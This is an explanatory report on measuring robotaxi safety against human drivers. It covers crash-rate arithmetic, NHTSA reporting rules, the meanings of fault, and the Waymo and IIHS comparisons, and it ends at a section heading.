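# Measuring whether AI is safer than humans when failures arise from their interaction

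## What does it mean to say that an AI driver is safer than a human one?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the software and sensors that do all the driving within set conditions, without a human supervisor. The best-known examples are in robotaxis, which carry paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. The companies that run them, and some independent researchers, say they are safer than human drivers. Most of the evidence compares how often AI-driven and human-driven cars crash over a given distance. Road traffic suits this comparison better than most settings in which AI systems and people work around each other, because crash reports are public, mileage figures exist for both sides, and the law on fault is long established and detailed. But crashes usually involve more than one vehicle, and a crash between an AI-driven car and a human-driven one counts in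 the safety records of both.

The same crash can count against the AI driver, the human driver or both, depending on the counting method. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb in front of a robotaxi. The robotaxi brakes and stops in time, but the driver of the car behind looks up too late and runs into the back of it. US rules may require the robotaxi company to report the crash, and a count based only on such reports will hold it against the AI. Counting every vehicle in every crash, regardless of fault, adds one vehicle for the AI and one for the humans. Counting only the vehicle that drove into the other adds one for the humans alone. The pedestrian may not be recorded at all. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a comparison of robotaxi and human crashes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, uses nearly this case to explain that it classes a crash as involving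 a pedestrian only if a vehicle touched one.

### Who is driving

SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) supplies the field's vocabulary and sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). A system at Level 3 or above is called an automated driving system (ADS). *Levels of Automation*, from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the levels more plainly. At Level 2, the system steers, accelerates and brakes continuously, but the human is fully responsible and must watch the road. At Level 3, the system drives and the human must be available to take over on request. A Level 4 system, such as a robotaxi, needs no human driver but works only within limited service areas. A Level 5 system would drive on all roads in all conditions.

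A level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at different levels on the same trip. It also describes the role the design gives the human, regardless of what the human actually does. In SAE International's example, a person who has stopped watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver.

For measuring safety, the simpler division between driverless operation and supervised automation matters more. In driverless operation, an ADS drives with no human driver in the vehicle. In supervised automation, a human must watch and take over when needed, as with Level 2 driver assistance or a Level 4 car with a test driver. If the car that braked for the pedestrian had a test driver aboard, the test driver might have been the one who braked, and the pedestrian's escape would be evidence about the ADS and the driver together. Early mileage claims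 for self-driving cars had this weakness. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) points out that test drivers supervised those miles closely and had to intervene to prevent hazardous situations.

Humans can still play a part in driverless operation. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and is now the company with the most public data, calls this operation "rider-only", though Teoh and colleagues note that the cars often carry no rider. Its cars can contact a remote human agent for extra information when a scene is unusual or hard to interpret.

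### From crashes to rates

The number of crashes alone is a poor measure of safety, because a fleet that doubles its mileage will have about twice as many crashes even if its driving stays the same. Tesla accounts for most of the Level 2 crash reports in the United States, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the size of Tesla's fleet than to any higher risk per mile.

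Researchers therefore divide crash counts by exposure, the opportunity to crash, which they usually measure in vehicle miles travelled. A group's crash involvement rate is the number of its vehicles in crashes, regardless of fault, divided by the miles the group drove. The human benchmark is the crash involvement rate of human drivers in the same places and period. The rate ratio is the AI's rate divided by the human benchmark. If the AI's cars have 2 involvements per million miles and human drivers have 4, the rate ratio is 0.5, so the AI's rate is 50% lower.

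Companies sometimes report miles per crash instead of crashes per mile, which makes differences hard to judge. Waymo repeats an example from the RAVE checklist, a set of recommended practices for studies of this kind. One system drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both beat their benchmarks by 250,000 miles per crash, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

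Dividing crashes by miles driven is not enough to make a comparison fair. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) rates exposure-adjusted studies above raw incident reports as evidence, but notes that their validity still depends on how researchers account for geography, operating conditions and the operational design domain (the conditions the system was designed for) when they build the benchmark. Dense districts generally have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. A fleet that works mostly downtown will look worse than it is against a county-wide average, so Waymo weights its human benchmark by where its own cars drive. Crash rates are also generally higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the hour of the day because the human mileage data are available only as annual averages.

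The numerator of a crash rate needs as much care as the denominator, because it can count either crashes or crashed vehicles. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then collide, that is one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles. It is also two crashed vehicles in 200 miles, or 1 per 100 miles. Now suppose a robotaxi covers 100 miles and collides with a human driver from outside the fleet. The company knows its own mileage and crashes, so its figure is 1 crashed vehicle per 100 miles. The robotaxi has done exactly as well as each of the human drivers, but an analyst who compares its 1 with the humans' 0.5 will conclude that it crashes twice as often. The human rate of 0.5 is one crash divided by the miles of both cars, while the fleet's rate is one crashed vehicle divided by the fleet's miles alone.

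This example comes from Waymo, which has an interest in the point, but the arithmetic is sound and the national figures support it. In 2022, US police recorded 5,930,496 crashes involving 10,528,849 vehicles over about 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as the average American driver would appear to crash nearly 1.8 times as often if its rate were compared with the lower figure. That figure is easy to find because agencies' summaries often list crashes but not the vehicles involved. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* gives the human baseline as about 2.1 crashes per million miles, which is a reasonable measure of the national burden of crashes but the wrong comparison for a fleet's involvement rate.

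Counting injured people creates a different bias. When two robotaxis from the same fleet hit each other, the injuries are spread over the miles of two fleet cars instead of one. Teoh and colleagues mention two such collisions, both minor sideswipes between cars of Cruise, a former robotaxi operator, in April and May 2023. As a fleet grows, these collisions become more likely, so its injuries per mile would appear to fall even if each car crashed as often as before.

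The number of miles a fleet must drive to show that it is safer than human drivers depends on how rare the event is. Suppose human drivers crash at a rate of r per mile. If the AI were no safer, the chance that it would drive m miles without a crash is e^(−rm), on the usual assumption that crashes happen independently at a steady rate. For 99% confidence that the AI is better, this chance must fall to 0.01, which happens when rm reaches about 4.6. If r is 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, that takes roughly 1.4 million crash-free miles. Fatal crashes are far rarer, and *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* cites a calculation by Smith that puts the requirement for them at 300 million miles.

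Even a perfectly functioning automated car cannot avoid every collision while it shares the road with human drivers, pedestrians and wildlife. A large fleet's crash involvement rate therefore won't fall to zero, which makes the rate ratio harder to interpret. Imagine a city where every crash is a rear-end collision between two cars, and where human drivers hit someone twice and are hit twice per million miles, for 4 involvements in all. An AI that never hits anyone, but is hit as often as a human driver, has 2 involvements and a rate ratio of 0.5. Suppose another AI also never hits anyone, but brakes so abruptly that others run into it three times per million miles. Its ratio is 0.75, so its involvement rate is 25% lower than the human drivers', even though it is hit from behind 50% more often than they are.

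### What "fault" can mean

Asking who was at fault in the abrupt braker's crash conflates four questions: who struck whom, who broke a rule or drove carelessly, who could have prevented the crash by acting differently, and who must pay.

Who struck whom depends only on the geometry of the collision. In the crash with the pedestrian, the human's car is the striking vehicle and the robotaxi is the struck vehicle, regardless of the reason for the braking.

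Carelessness is a judgement about conduct. When a driver looks up too late and hits a robotaxi that has stopped for a pedestrian, only the driver is careless. If the robotaxi instead brakes hard for a plastic bag, and the driver behind is alert but following a little too closely, the striking vehicle is the same but there is a fair case that both parties drove badly. Teoh and colleagues allow for this by coding separately whether the robotaxi was the striking vehicle and whether it was the primary contributor to the crash.

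Often, several parties could have prevented a crash. In this one, the human driver could have watched the road, the pedestrian could have waited, and the robotaxi could perhaps have seen someone near the kerb and begun to slow earlier and more gently. That does not mean the pedestrian or the robotaxi was careless. *Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2016 analysis of early crashes in testing, reported that crashes where the other driver was at fault mostly happened because that driver had expected the automated car to behave differently. A more predictable car might have avoided a collision even when the other driver was at fault under the traffic rules.

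Insurers and courts decide who pays for a crash, and in many places they can divide the damages between careless parties by percentage. In the plastic-bag version, the human driver and the robotaxi company might each pay a share. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) quotes a proposal under which "no liability attaches" if the automated vehicle imitates how a hypothetical reasonable human driver reduces risk. Under such a rule, a company could owe nothing for a crash that a machine with faster reactions would have prevented.

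Waymo gives no fault information in its public comparison, explaining that fault is a legal determination. That is true of who must pay for a crash, but it is a weaker reason to leave out how the crash happened. Which car drove into the other is a physical fact, and investigators can form a view, without waiting for a court, on whether a driver was careless and whether the crash was avoidable.

### Safer than what?

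AI drivers are usually compared with all human drivers currently on the road, including those who are drunk, reading their phones, or driving old cars without modern safety features. Waymo calls this benchmark the status quo, and it is the natural baseline for asking what happens when a robotaxi mile replaces an average human one. Teoh and colleagues also use it, but warn that a crash rate below the human one does not by itself make a deployment "safe", because the benchmark reflects how people drive on average, not how well a person could drive.

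An AI driver can be safer than the average human driver but less safe than an attentive, sober one. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers average 4 crash involvements per million miles, and that impaired or distracted driving accounts for 5% of the miles and 40% of the involvements. The rate for the remaining miles is then about 2.5 per million. An AI with a rate of 3 per million is 25% better than the average driver and almost 20% worse than the attentive, sober one. Nobody records how many miles people drive sober with their eyes on the road, so researchers cannot readily calculate this benchmark from real traffic. In its work on collision avoidance, Waymo instead compares its system with a reference driver that it calls NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict".

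Regulators have moved towards this stricter standard. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the global rules a UN vehicle forum adopted in June 2026 require an ADS to match or exceed a competent human driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the January draft said "competent and careful". Regulators are still discussing how to test for that. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists "competent and careful driver assessments" on the agenda of a UN working group that meets in The Hague from 7 December 2026. The AI does well by this standard in the crash with the pedestrian, because a competent and careful human in the robotaxi's place would also have braked, and the car behind would probably have hit that driver's car too.

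A city government may care less about any driver's skill than about how many crashes happen with robotaxis on its streets, compared with how many would have happened without them. This depends on which trips the robotaxis replace. If other drivers' crash rates stay the same, total crashes fall only when the human miles that robotaxis displace, divided by the miles that robotaxis drive, exceed the rate ratio. At a ratio of 0.2, each robotaxi mile has to displace more than a fifth of a human-driven mile on average. A robotaxi displaces no human-driven miles when its ride replaces a walk or when it returns empty to the depot. Teoh and colleagues caution that extra traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit. Waymo replies that, with crash reductions of more than 80%, its service would have to increase overall mileage by over 80% to cause a net increase in crashes, which it thinks unrealistic.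 That threshold does not follow from the crash reduction, because the result also depends on how much human driving is displaced. If robotaxis with a ratio of 0.2 took over all driving, total mileage could grow to five times its old level before crashes returned to theirs, whereas crashes would rise from the start if every robotaxi mile were an additional one.

A robotaxi with nobody inside has no occupant to hurt, so empty trips lower its rate of injury crashes even if it drives no better. This biases the rate as a measure of driving skill, but the city may still benefit from having fewer people in cars that crash, as long as the empty miles don't add too much traffic.

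The assumption that other drivers' crash rates stay the same may also fail. Waymo's comparison includes crashes in which someone runs into a stopped robotaxi, but leaves out those in which nothing touched the robotaxi, because police data do not list untouched vehicles and Waymo wants the two sides of the comparison to match. If a driver swerves around a braking robotaxi and hits a car in the next lane, the city has a crash that does not count toward the AI's crash involvement rate.

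## Do crash reports count the same events for AI and human drivers?

A robotaxi company has to report far more than a human driver does, and its cars' sensors pick up contacts that a human driver might miss. In July 2024, a robotaxi leaving a San Francisco parking garage stopped to let a cyclist pass. The cyclist slowed, reached out and touched the stationary car, then dropped the bicycle and fell. Waymo reported this as an alleged collision (Waymo, 2024). If the car had had a human driver, there would probably be no record of the event. Before calculating crash rates per mile, a researcher has to decide which events in the AI crash data would also have appeared in the human data.

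### What companies must report

Since 2014, California has required companies that test Level 4 vehicles on its public roads to file Form OL 316 after any crash that causes death, injury or property damage, however slight. Human drivers typically have to report a crash to the police only if the damage reaches about $1,000, so OL 316 reports include many scrapes of a kind missing from human crash data.

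The national rule is the Standing General Order (SGO), which NHTSA first issued in 2021. It applies only to the companies it names, so private owners have no duty to report under it. The current text, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), counts physical contact that allegedly causes any damage or injury as a crash. It also counts a company's vehicle as involved if the vehicle's steering, braking or other behaviour allegedly contributed to a collision between others, even if nothing touched it. A company must report even if it has not yet verified the allegation. Failing to report risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, so a cautious company will file doubtful cases.

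The threshold for reporting a crash is lower for ADS than for Level 2 vehicles. For both, companies must report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For ADS, companies must also report a crash within five days if any vehicle is towed away, and must file monthly reports on crashes that caused only property damage. The federal data can therefore include a robotaxi crash that only dented the car but omit a similar crash involving a Level 2 car.

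Until 16 June 2025, reports on ADS vehicles covered any physical contact. The third amendment, which took effect that day, excludes minor crashes with expected damage of $1,000 or less, unless the ADS vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that some types of crash had seldom led to follow-up, and says most crashes reportable under the old rules still are. NHTSA keeps the earlier files in a separate archive.

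The new threshold is closer to the one for police reports, but whether a trivial two-vehicle contact is reported now depends on which vehicle hit the other. Suppose a fleet has 100 such contacts in a month, and the other vehicle hits the robotaxi in 90 of them. The company used to report all 100 and now reports only the 10 in which the robotaxi hit the other vehicle. In the federal data, the share of these contacts in which the robotaxi hit the other vehicle rises from 10% to 100%, although its driving has not changed.

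In 2026, NHTSA sought the approval it needed from the Office of Management and Budget to continue collecting the data for three more years. During the consultation, Teoh and colleagues' employer, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026), asked NHTSA to make every fleet report its mileage by month and location, to keep one up-to-date record per crash, and to stop companies from redacting entire accounts of what happened.

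NHTSA declined to add mileage reporting to the SGO. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning system for defects, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparison of technologies, and argues that mileage reports would change the order's focus and add to the reporting burden. NHTSA can still demand mileage during an investigation. It also plans to turn the order into a regulation, which may lead it to reconsider mileage reporting. The refusal makes sense for an agency looking for defects, since a single suspicious crash can justify an investigation whatever the fleet's mileage. But outside researchers must rely on companies that choose to publish their mileage, and Waymo was the only one whose figures Teoh and colleagues could use.

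### What human drivers leave unreported

Human crash counts come mostly from police reports, which miss many crashes. Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate by Blincoe and colleagues (2023) that over half of American crashes in 2019 went unreported, as did about a third of those with injuries. Some of the unreported crashes probably caused too little damage to meet the legal reporting threshold, which was $300 in Arizona and $1,000 in California and Texas, the three states where Waymo ran driverless cars during the IIHS study. Police files also typically omit crashes on private property, such as parking lots and driveways.

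Robotaxi companies' reports under the federal Standing General Order (SGO) include many minor collisions that police reports miss. Waymo calculates that in 41% of its SGO-reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's velocity changed by less than 1 mph. Collisions like these usually cause only dents and scratches. Comparing raw SGO reports with police reports will therefore make the AI look much worse than it is.

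One remedy is to add an estimate of the missing crashes to the human count. If 32% of injury crashes go unreported, the police count is 68% of the true one, and dividing by 0.68 raises the human benchmark by 47%. A ratio of AI to human crash rates of 0.5 would then fall to 0.34. Waymo adjusts its injury crash benchmark for 32% underreporting, so part of the advantage it reports on that measure depends on a national estimate. Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may differ in the cities where its cars drive. Teoh and colleagues note that this method also assumes the crashes people don't report resemble the minor contacts that robotaxi companies do report.

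Researchers can also limit the comparison to crashes that are likely to be recorded for both AI and human drivers, such as those that set off an airbag or seriously injure someone. This leaves a much smaller sample. Waymo doesn't correct its human benchmarks for these crashes, because it has no estimate of how many airbag crashes go unreported. If some human crashes are still missing, its figures understate the AI's advantage.

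Teoh and colleagues instead read the AI's crash reports and discarded those that a human driver would probably not have made.

### From 1,692 records to 736 crashes

The IIHS study starts with 1,692 SGO records on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates. Companies often filed updates as new records. General Motors, which owned Cruise, also duplicated Cruise's reports, and Transdev, the contractor that handled Waymo's test drivers, duplicated reports on Waymo's supervised cars. Merging these left 977 separate incidents.

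The study then excluded 239 incidents based on their narratives, the free-text accounts in which companies describe each event. In 88 cases, the event had happened off the public road, for example in a parking garage or a hotel driveway. In 76, there was no real crash; for example, a car had run over small debris or been hit by a parking gate arm. In 107, a human had been driving in the time leading up to the crash. The SGO includes these because it covers any crash in which the system was engaged at some point in the preceding 30 seconds. Some incidents were excluded for more than one reason, so these figures add up to more than 239. If a test driver took over only to avoid an imminent collision, the study still counted the ADS as driving, so that a failed attempt to avoid the crash would not remove it from the system's record. Two more incidents had narratives too incomplete to judge, which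 left 736 crashes.

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) cleaned the same federal data and counted 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024. Jang removed an incident based on its narrative only if the narrative clearly disqualified it. Careful analysts can evidently differ by about a tenth on the number of crashes, even before judging their severity.

### Would a reasonable person have called the police?

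For each of the 736 crashes, Teoh and colleagues asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two of the three authors had to agree, and all three discussed the cases where they did not. The condition about sensors matters because a very light knock can damage exposed equipment and leave the car unable to drive. The authors considered the impact, damage, injuries and possible reasons for any tow, but did not estimate repair costs. They always treated an airbag deployment as reportable. They thought a police report unlikely if someone complained of pain but left the scene.

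Of the 736 crashes, 80 were judged police-reportable, 79 doubtful and 577 not reportable, so 159, or 22%, were possibly reportable. That share ranged from 83% for head-on crashes to 7% for those in which a vehicle was reversing. All the analyses include the doubtful cases, which raises the AI's crash rate. Leaving them out would cut Waymo's rate by 61%, because 39 of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes used to calculate it are doubtful.

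The test accounts for both the damage threshold and underreporting, since it is based on what people would do rather than what the law requires. It may still be too strict on the AI, because a "reasonable person" is probably more conscientious than actual drivers, who fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police.

To check their judgements, the authors looked for signs of police involvement elsewhere in the SGO data, such as a note that a police agency was investigating. They found such signs for 16% of the crashes they had judged not reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 68% of the reportable ones. This steady rise suggests that the judgements have some validity. They also infer that the police may have received even fewer reports than the method estimates, which would make it conservative.

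This check supports the paper's ranking of the crashes better than it supports the figure of 22%. Police had some involvement in 16% of the 577 crashes that the paper discarded, or about 92, and in about 33 and 54 crashes in the other two groups. The total of roughly 180 is more than the 159 crashes that the paper classed as possibly reportable. Police may come to a minor crash because a robotaxi is involved, and they don't always file a report, so the total doesn't prove that the paper discarded too many.

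Jang asked a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, a similar question and gave it written criteria. In a set of crashes restricted to match the IIHS set, the model rated 27% as possibly reportable. Police involvement again rose from group to group, from 13% to 24% to 50%. The overall results of the two studies are close, but Jang and Teoh and colleagues interpret the reasonable person differently. Under Jang's criteria, any complaint of pain or any collision with a pedestrian or cyclist is enough for a report. Teoh and colleagues judged only 15% of pedestrian collisions possibly reportable.

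Both methods depend on narratives written by the operators, which can leave out relevant facts. Jang found 512 crashes for which the operator had named a police agency elsewhere on the form. The model rated 240 of them not reportable, and in 237 of those the narrative did not mention the police. Jang therefore treats the reportable share as a lower bound. The model's rating also changed about 18% of the time when Jang edited narratives in ways that should have made no difference, such as changing the operator's name.

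Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a journalists' review of recent crash reports, notes that Tesla redacts the narratives in its reports to NHTSA, so outsiders cannot apply the test to its robotaxis. Reading narratives by hand will also become impractical. Teoh and colleagues call their method unsustainable, and NHTSA now expects about 5,400 reportable ADS crashes a year.

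### Distortions from how fleets operate

Even in a clean file, an analyst can easily select the wrong crashes. The SGO form has a field for the type of driver or operator, and companies have filled it in differently for driverless operation. Waymo enters "None" when nobody is at the wheel, while Cruise entered "Remote". Jang found 456 crashes marked "None" from 2021 to 2024, and all but one were Waymo's. Including the "Remote" entries raises the total to 576, of which 121 belong to other companies. A researcher who filters for "None" would therefore be drawing conclusions about driverless cars in general almost entirely from Waymo's crashes.

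This matters because Cruise's reports described more serious crashes. Teoh and colleagues, who count both entries as driverless, judged 37% of the "Remote" crashes possibly reportable, compared with 17% of those marked "None". Counting both entries as driverless has its own weakness, because the form does not distinguish a remote worker who advises the car from one who steers it, and in the second case a human is arguably driving.

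A tow is probably a weaker sign of a serious crash for an automated car than for an ordinary one, which few people would have towed if they could drive it home. In Jang's full set of 2,450 crashes from 2021 to 2026, only the automated car was towed in 791, while the other party's vehicle was towed in 159. Automated cars are mostly the stationary vehicle that someone else hits, so Jang argues that damage alone should have produced the opposite pattern. The likelier explanation is that a fleet operator recovers any car that cannot resume driving itself, even when the damage is slight.

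The choice of which tows count as signs of a serious crash can reverse a finding. Jang first counted a crash as serious if it involved an airbag deployment, any tow, or an injury beyond a complaint of pain. By that definition, 1,052 of the 2,450 crashes were serious. When Jang ignored tows of the automated car, the number fell to 384. Under the first definition, in the years with human data, reversing crashes made up about ten times as large a share of serious crashes for the AI as for humans. Under the second, the AI had no serious reversing crashes, because every one of them had qualified only through a tow of the automated car.

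The same problem affects one of the changes IIHS proposed. IIHS asked NHTSA to mark which crashes fall in the five-day category because, IIHS said, these are closer to what police record. But any tow puts an ADS crash in that category, so it will include many crashes after which a human could have driven the car away.

Empty cars have the opposite effect and make the AI's crashes look milder. Jang found that someone was hurt in 28% of 167 driverless crashes and 66% of human crashes, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. But 87 of the automated cars had nobody inside. Among the 80 crashes where the car had passengers, 44% involved an injury, which narrows the gap to 21.8 points. About 42% of the apparent difference in severity therefore comes from empty cars.

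This adjustment is imperfect, because a car carrying a passenger may drive at different times and on different routes from an empty one that is repositioning. It also applies to the share of crashes that hurt someone, so it does not mean that 42% of a reduction in injury crashes per mile is spurious. Waymo argues that empty cars cannot explain most of its advantage, because it has a similar advantage on airbag deployments, and its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. This argument is strong, but it does not show how much empty cars add to the advantage on injuries.

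### Crashes in which nothing touches the AI's car

To match police data, Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes involving robotaxis waiting in valid parking spaces, which police treat as fixed objects. It also leaves out the no-contact crashes mentioned earlier, which the SGO includes if the robotaxi allegedly contributed to them.

A crash in San Francisco in October 2025 shows what this difference can leave out. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a robotaxi carrying a passenger took an on-ramp in the rain, drove about 30 metres along the rightmost lane and stopped where there was no shoulder. It stayed there for two minutes and 18 seconds while two buses and two passenger vehicles went around it. An SUV then came off the ramp, moved into the lane to the left of the Waymo and hit the side of a pickup truck already there. The pickup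 went out of control, broke through the barrier and fell to the road below. Nothing touched the Waymo, which drove on by itself after its passenger got out.

The report doesn't include a reason for the stop. Understanding AI attributes it to a routing error that sent the car onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge, although Waymo had not qualified it for freeways. The car could not continue and stopped in the lane. Waymo answered "Yes" when the form asked whether the car was within its operational design domain, which is hard to reconcile with that account. Two people in the pickup complained of back pain but declined to go to hospital.

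The crash is in the federal file because Waymo reported it in the five-day category after a tow truck removed a vehicle. Waymo's published rules exclude it from the comparison with human drivers because nothing touched the robotaxi and the comparison covers only surface streets. Even on a surface street, the same crash would have added two vehicles, the SUV and the pickup, to the human count and none to the AI count.

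Serious crashes of this kind appear to be rare. Understanding AI looked at 78 crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026 that involved driverless Waymos and caused an injury or an airbag deployment. Only two involved no contact with the Waymo, and one of those was a rear-end collision involving a vehicle two places behind it. Leaving out both lowers the count by under 3%, which is far too little to explain a large difference in crash rates. The true number may be higher, because a company can report only the crashes it learns of, and a driver who swerves around a robotaxi and crashes may not tell its operator.

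Human drivers also stop in bad places and lead other vehicles to collide, and they aren't counted either if their own vehicles make no contact. Excluding these crashes favours the AI only if they make up a larger share of the crashes the AI causes or contributes to than of those human drivers cause or contribute to. Police data can't show whether this is true, because they also leave out human drivers whose vehicles made no contact.

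## What do comparisons that ignore fault show?

The two main comparisons of driverless cars with human drivers, one from Waymo and one from IIHS, count every crash a car is involved in, whoever caused it. Both find that Waymo's cars crash far less often than people do, but they allow for unreported human crashes in opposite ways, and their results for San Francisco differ sharply.

### Waymo's own figures

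By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the location-adjusted human benchmark of 3.77. An injury to anyone in the crash counts, including people outside the robotaxi. The rate of crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle was also 82% lower, at 0.29 against 1.61. The rate of crashes with a serious or fatal injury was 95% lower.

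The injury result depends partly on Waymo's adjustment for human crashes not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The airbag result, also 82%, has no such adjustment, so it is more reliable.

In its latest release, dated 24 September 2026, Waymo says that "at least 841 people" avoided injuries. Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes, and human drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same distance. Waymo assumes that each of the 841 extra crashes would have injured at least one person. "At least" is too strong, because the 1,024 includes an estimate of unreported crashes. With only police-recorded crashes, the difference would be about 510.

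Serious injuries are so rare that the 95% reduction is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. A standard calculation puts the 95% confidence interval for the reduction at roughly 85% to 99%, which is wide but far from zero. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time, so a couple of late reports could noticeably change the rate.

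Waymo's *From the road* (2026), published three months earlier, gave almost the same reductions over about 220 million miles and stressed that they had stayed consistent as the service expanded. But both releases give totals since driverless service began, which change slowly even if safety gets worse. If the reduction in injury crashes had dropped to 70% in the latest three months, the overall figure would still be about 80%.

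### The IIHS study

Teoh and colleagues studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024. They excluded crashes that a person would probably not have reported to the police, which left 64, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crash involvements per million miles. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower (rate ratio 0.32, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40).

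That interval accounts only for chance variation in a small number of crashes. It does not allow for mistakes about which crashes people would report, but those mistakes would have to be very large to overturn the result. A fleet with the human rate would have had about 203 crashes over the same distance. Waymo's count would reach that number only if 139 of the 308 driverless crashes excluded as not reportable were in fact reportable. Adding back the 16% of excluded crashes that showed signs of police involvement would raise the ratio only to about 0.56, if that share holds for Waymo's driverless cars.

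For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81%, almost exactly Waymo's figure. They adjusted the AI count downward, whereas Waymo adjusted the human count upward. They judged 31 of the 56 minor-injury crashes in their full sample, which covers all companies, to be not reportable. The agreement is reassuring because the two corrections rest on different assumptions, although both studies rely on Waymo's mileage and crash reports.

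### Differences between cities

| City | Injury crashes per million miles (Waymo, to June 2026): AI / human | Difference | Police-reportable crashes per million miles (Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024): AI / human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 / 1.95 | −71% | 1.10 / 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 / 6.71 | −90% | 1.56 / 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 / 2.49 | −65% | 1.16 / 4.01 | −71% |
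| Austin | 0.52 / 3.25 | −84% | 3.60 / 3.48 | +3% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 / 6.44 | −87% | not studied | |
| All | 0.67 / 3.77 | −82% | 1.28 / 4.06 | −68% |

In Waymo's comparison, the AI's injury rate is fairly similar across cities, while the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Most of the variation in injury reductions between cities therefore comes from differences in the human benchmark.

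San Francisco has the largest reduction in crashes in Waymo's figures and one of the smallest in the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues. Part of the gap arises because the studies count different kinds of crash. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS study gives a reduction of about 76% there. Geography probably explains most of the rest. The IIHS human data cover the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mainly in San Francisco itself. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is about 4.6 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.3 in the IIHS data. Calculated the same way, the two studies' benchmarks for Phoenix and Los Angeles are nearly equal. Waymo's benchmark better matches where its cars drive, so the IIHS study probably understates the AI's advantage in San Francisco.

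The increase in Austin means little, because Waymo had two crashes there and would be expected to have 1.9 at the human rate. Differences in the mix of cities don't explain the overall IIHS result. Los Angeles accounts for 41% of the human miles and 10% of Waymo's, but reweighting the human rates to match Waymo's mix changes the reduction only from 68% to 67%.

### Which crashes remain

Waymo also compares crashes by type, as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did for the company's first 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction is in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. Human drivers would have had 404 of these over the 271.3 million miles, and Waymo's cars had 15, which is 96% fewer. Waymo's cars also had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians (7 against 93) and 86% fewer involving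 cyclists (9 against 65).

The reduction is much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, at 48% (88 crashes against an expected 169). These crashes account for about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected of human drivers.

This does not by itself show how far the AI is responsible for them, because the category includes both crashes in which a robotaxi hits the car ahead and crashes in which it is hit from behind. When two human drivers have a rear-end crash, one hits the other, so roughly 85 of the 169 expected crashes should be of each kind. A robotaxi that never hit the car ahead, but was hit from behind as often as a human driver, would have about 85 crashes, close to the actual 88. A robotaxi that had both kinds of crash about half as often as human drivers would also have about 85. The IIHS data are closer to the first explanation, since Waymo's cars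 very seldom hit the car ahead. Even so, a robotaxi hit from behind may have braked for no good reason.

The airbag figures also suggest that other vehicles usually ran into the robotaxi. In crashes where any vehicle's airbag goes off, one goes off in the human driver's own car about two-thirds of the time, compared with about a sixth of the time for Waymo's cars. Frontal airbags mostly protect people in a car that hits something with its front, so they would go off less often in a car that is usually hit by others. Differences in speed or in how carmakers set their airbags could also contribute.

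Teoh and colleagues did not find the same concentration of front-to-rear crashes, which made up 30% of Waymo's crashes in their study and 31% of human drivers'. One possible reason is that people hit from behind often complain of pain, and Waymo's count includes crashes with alleged minor injuries, many of which Teoh and colleagues judged not reportable. Their numbers for individual crash types are also small. They found a slightly higher rate of cyclist crashes for Waymo than for human drivers, but from only three crashes, and the confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.38 to 3.69.

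### Should a comparison ignore fault?

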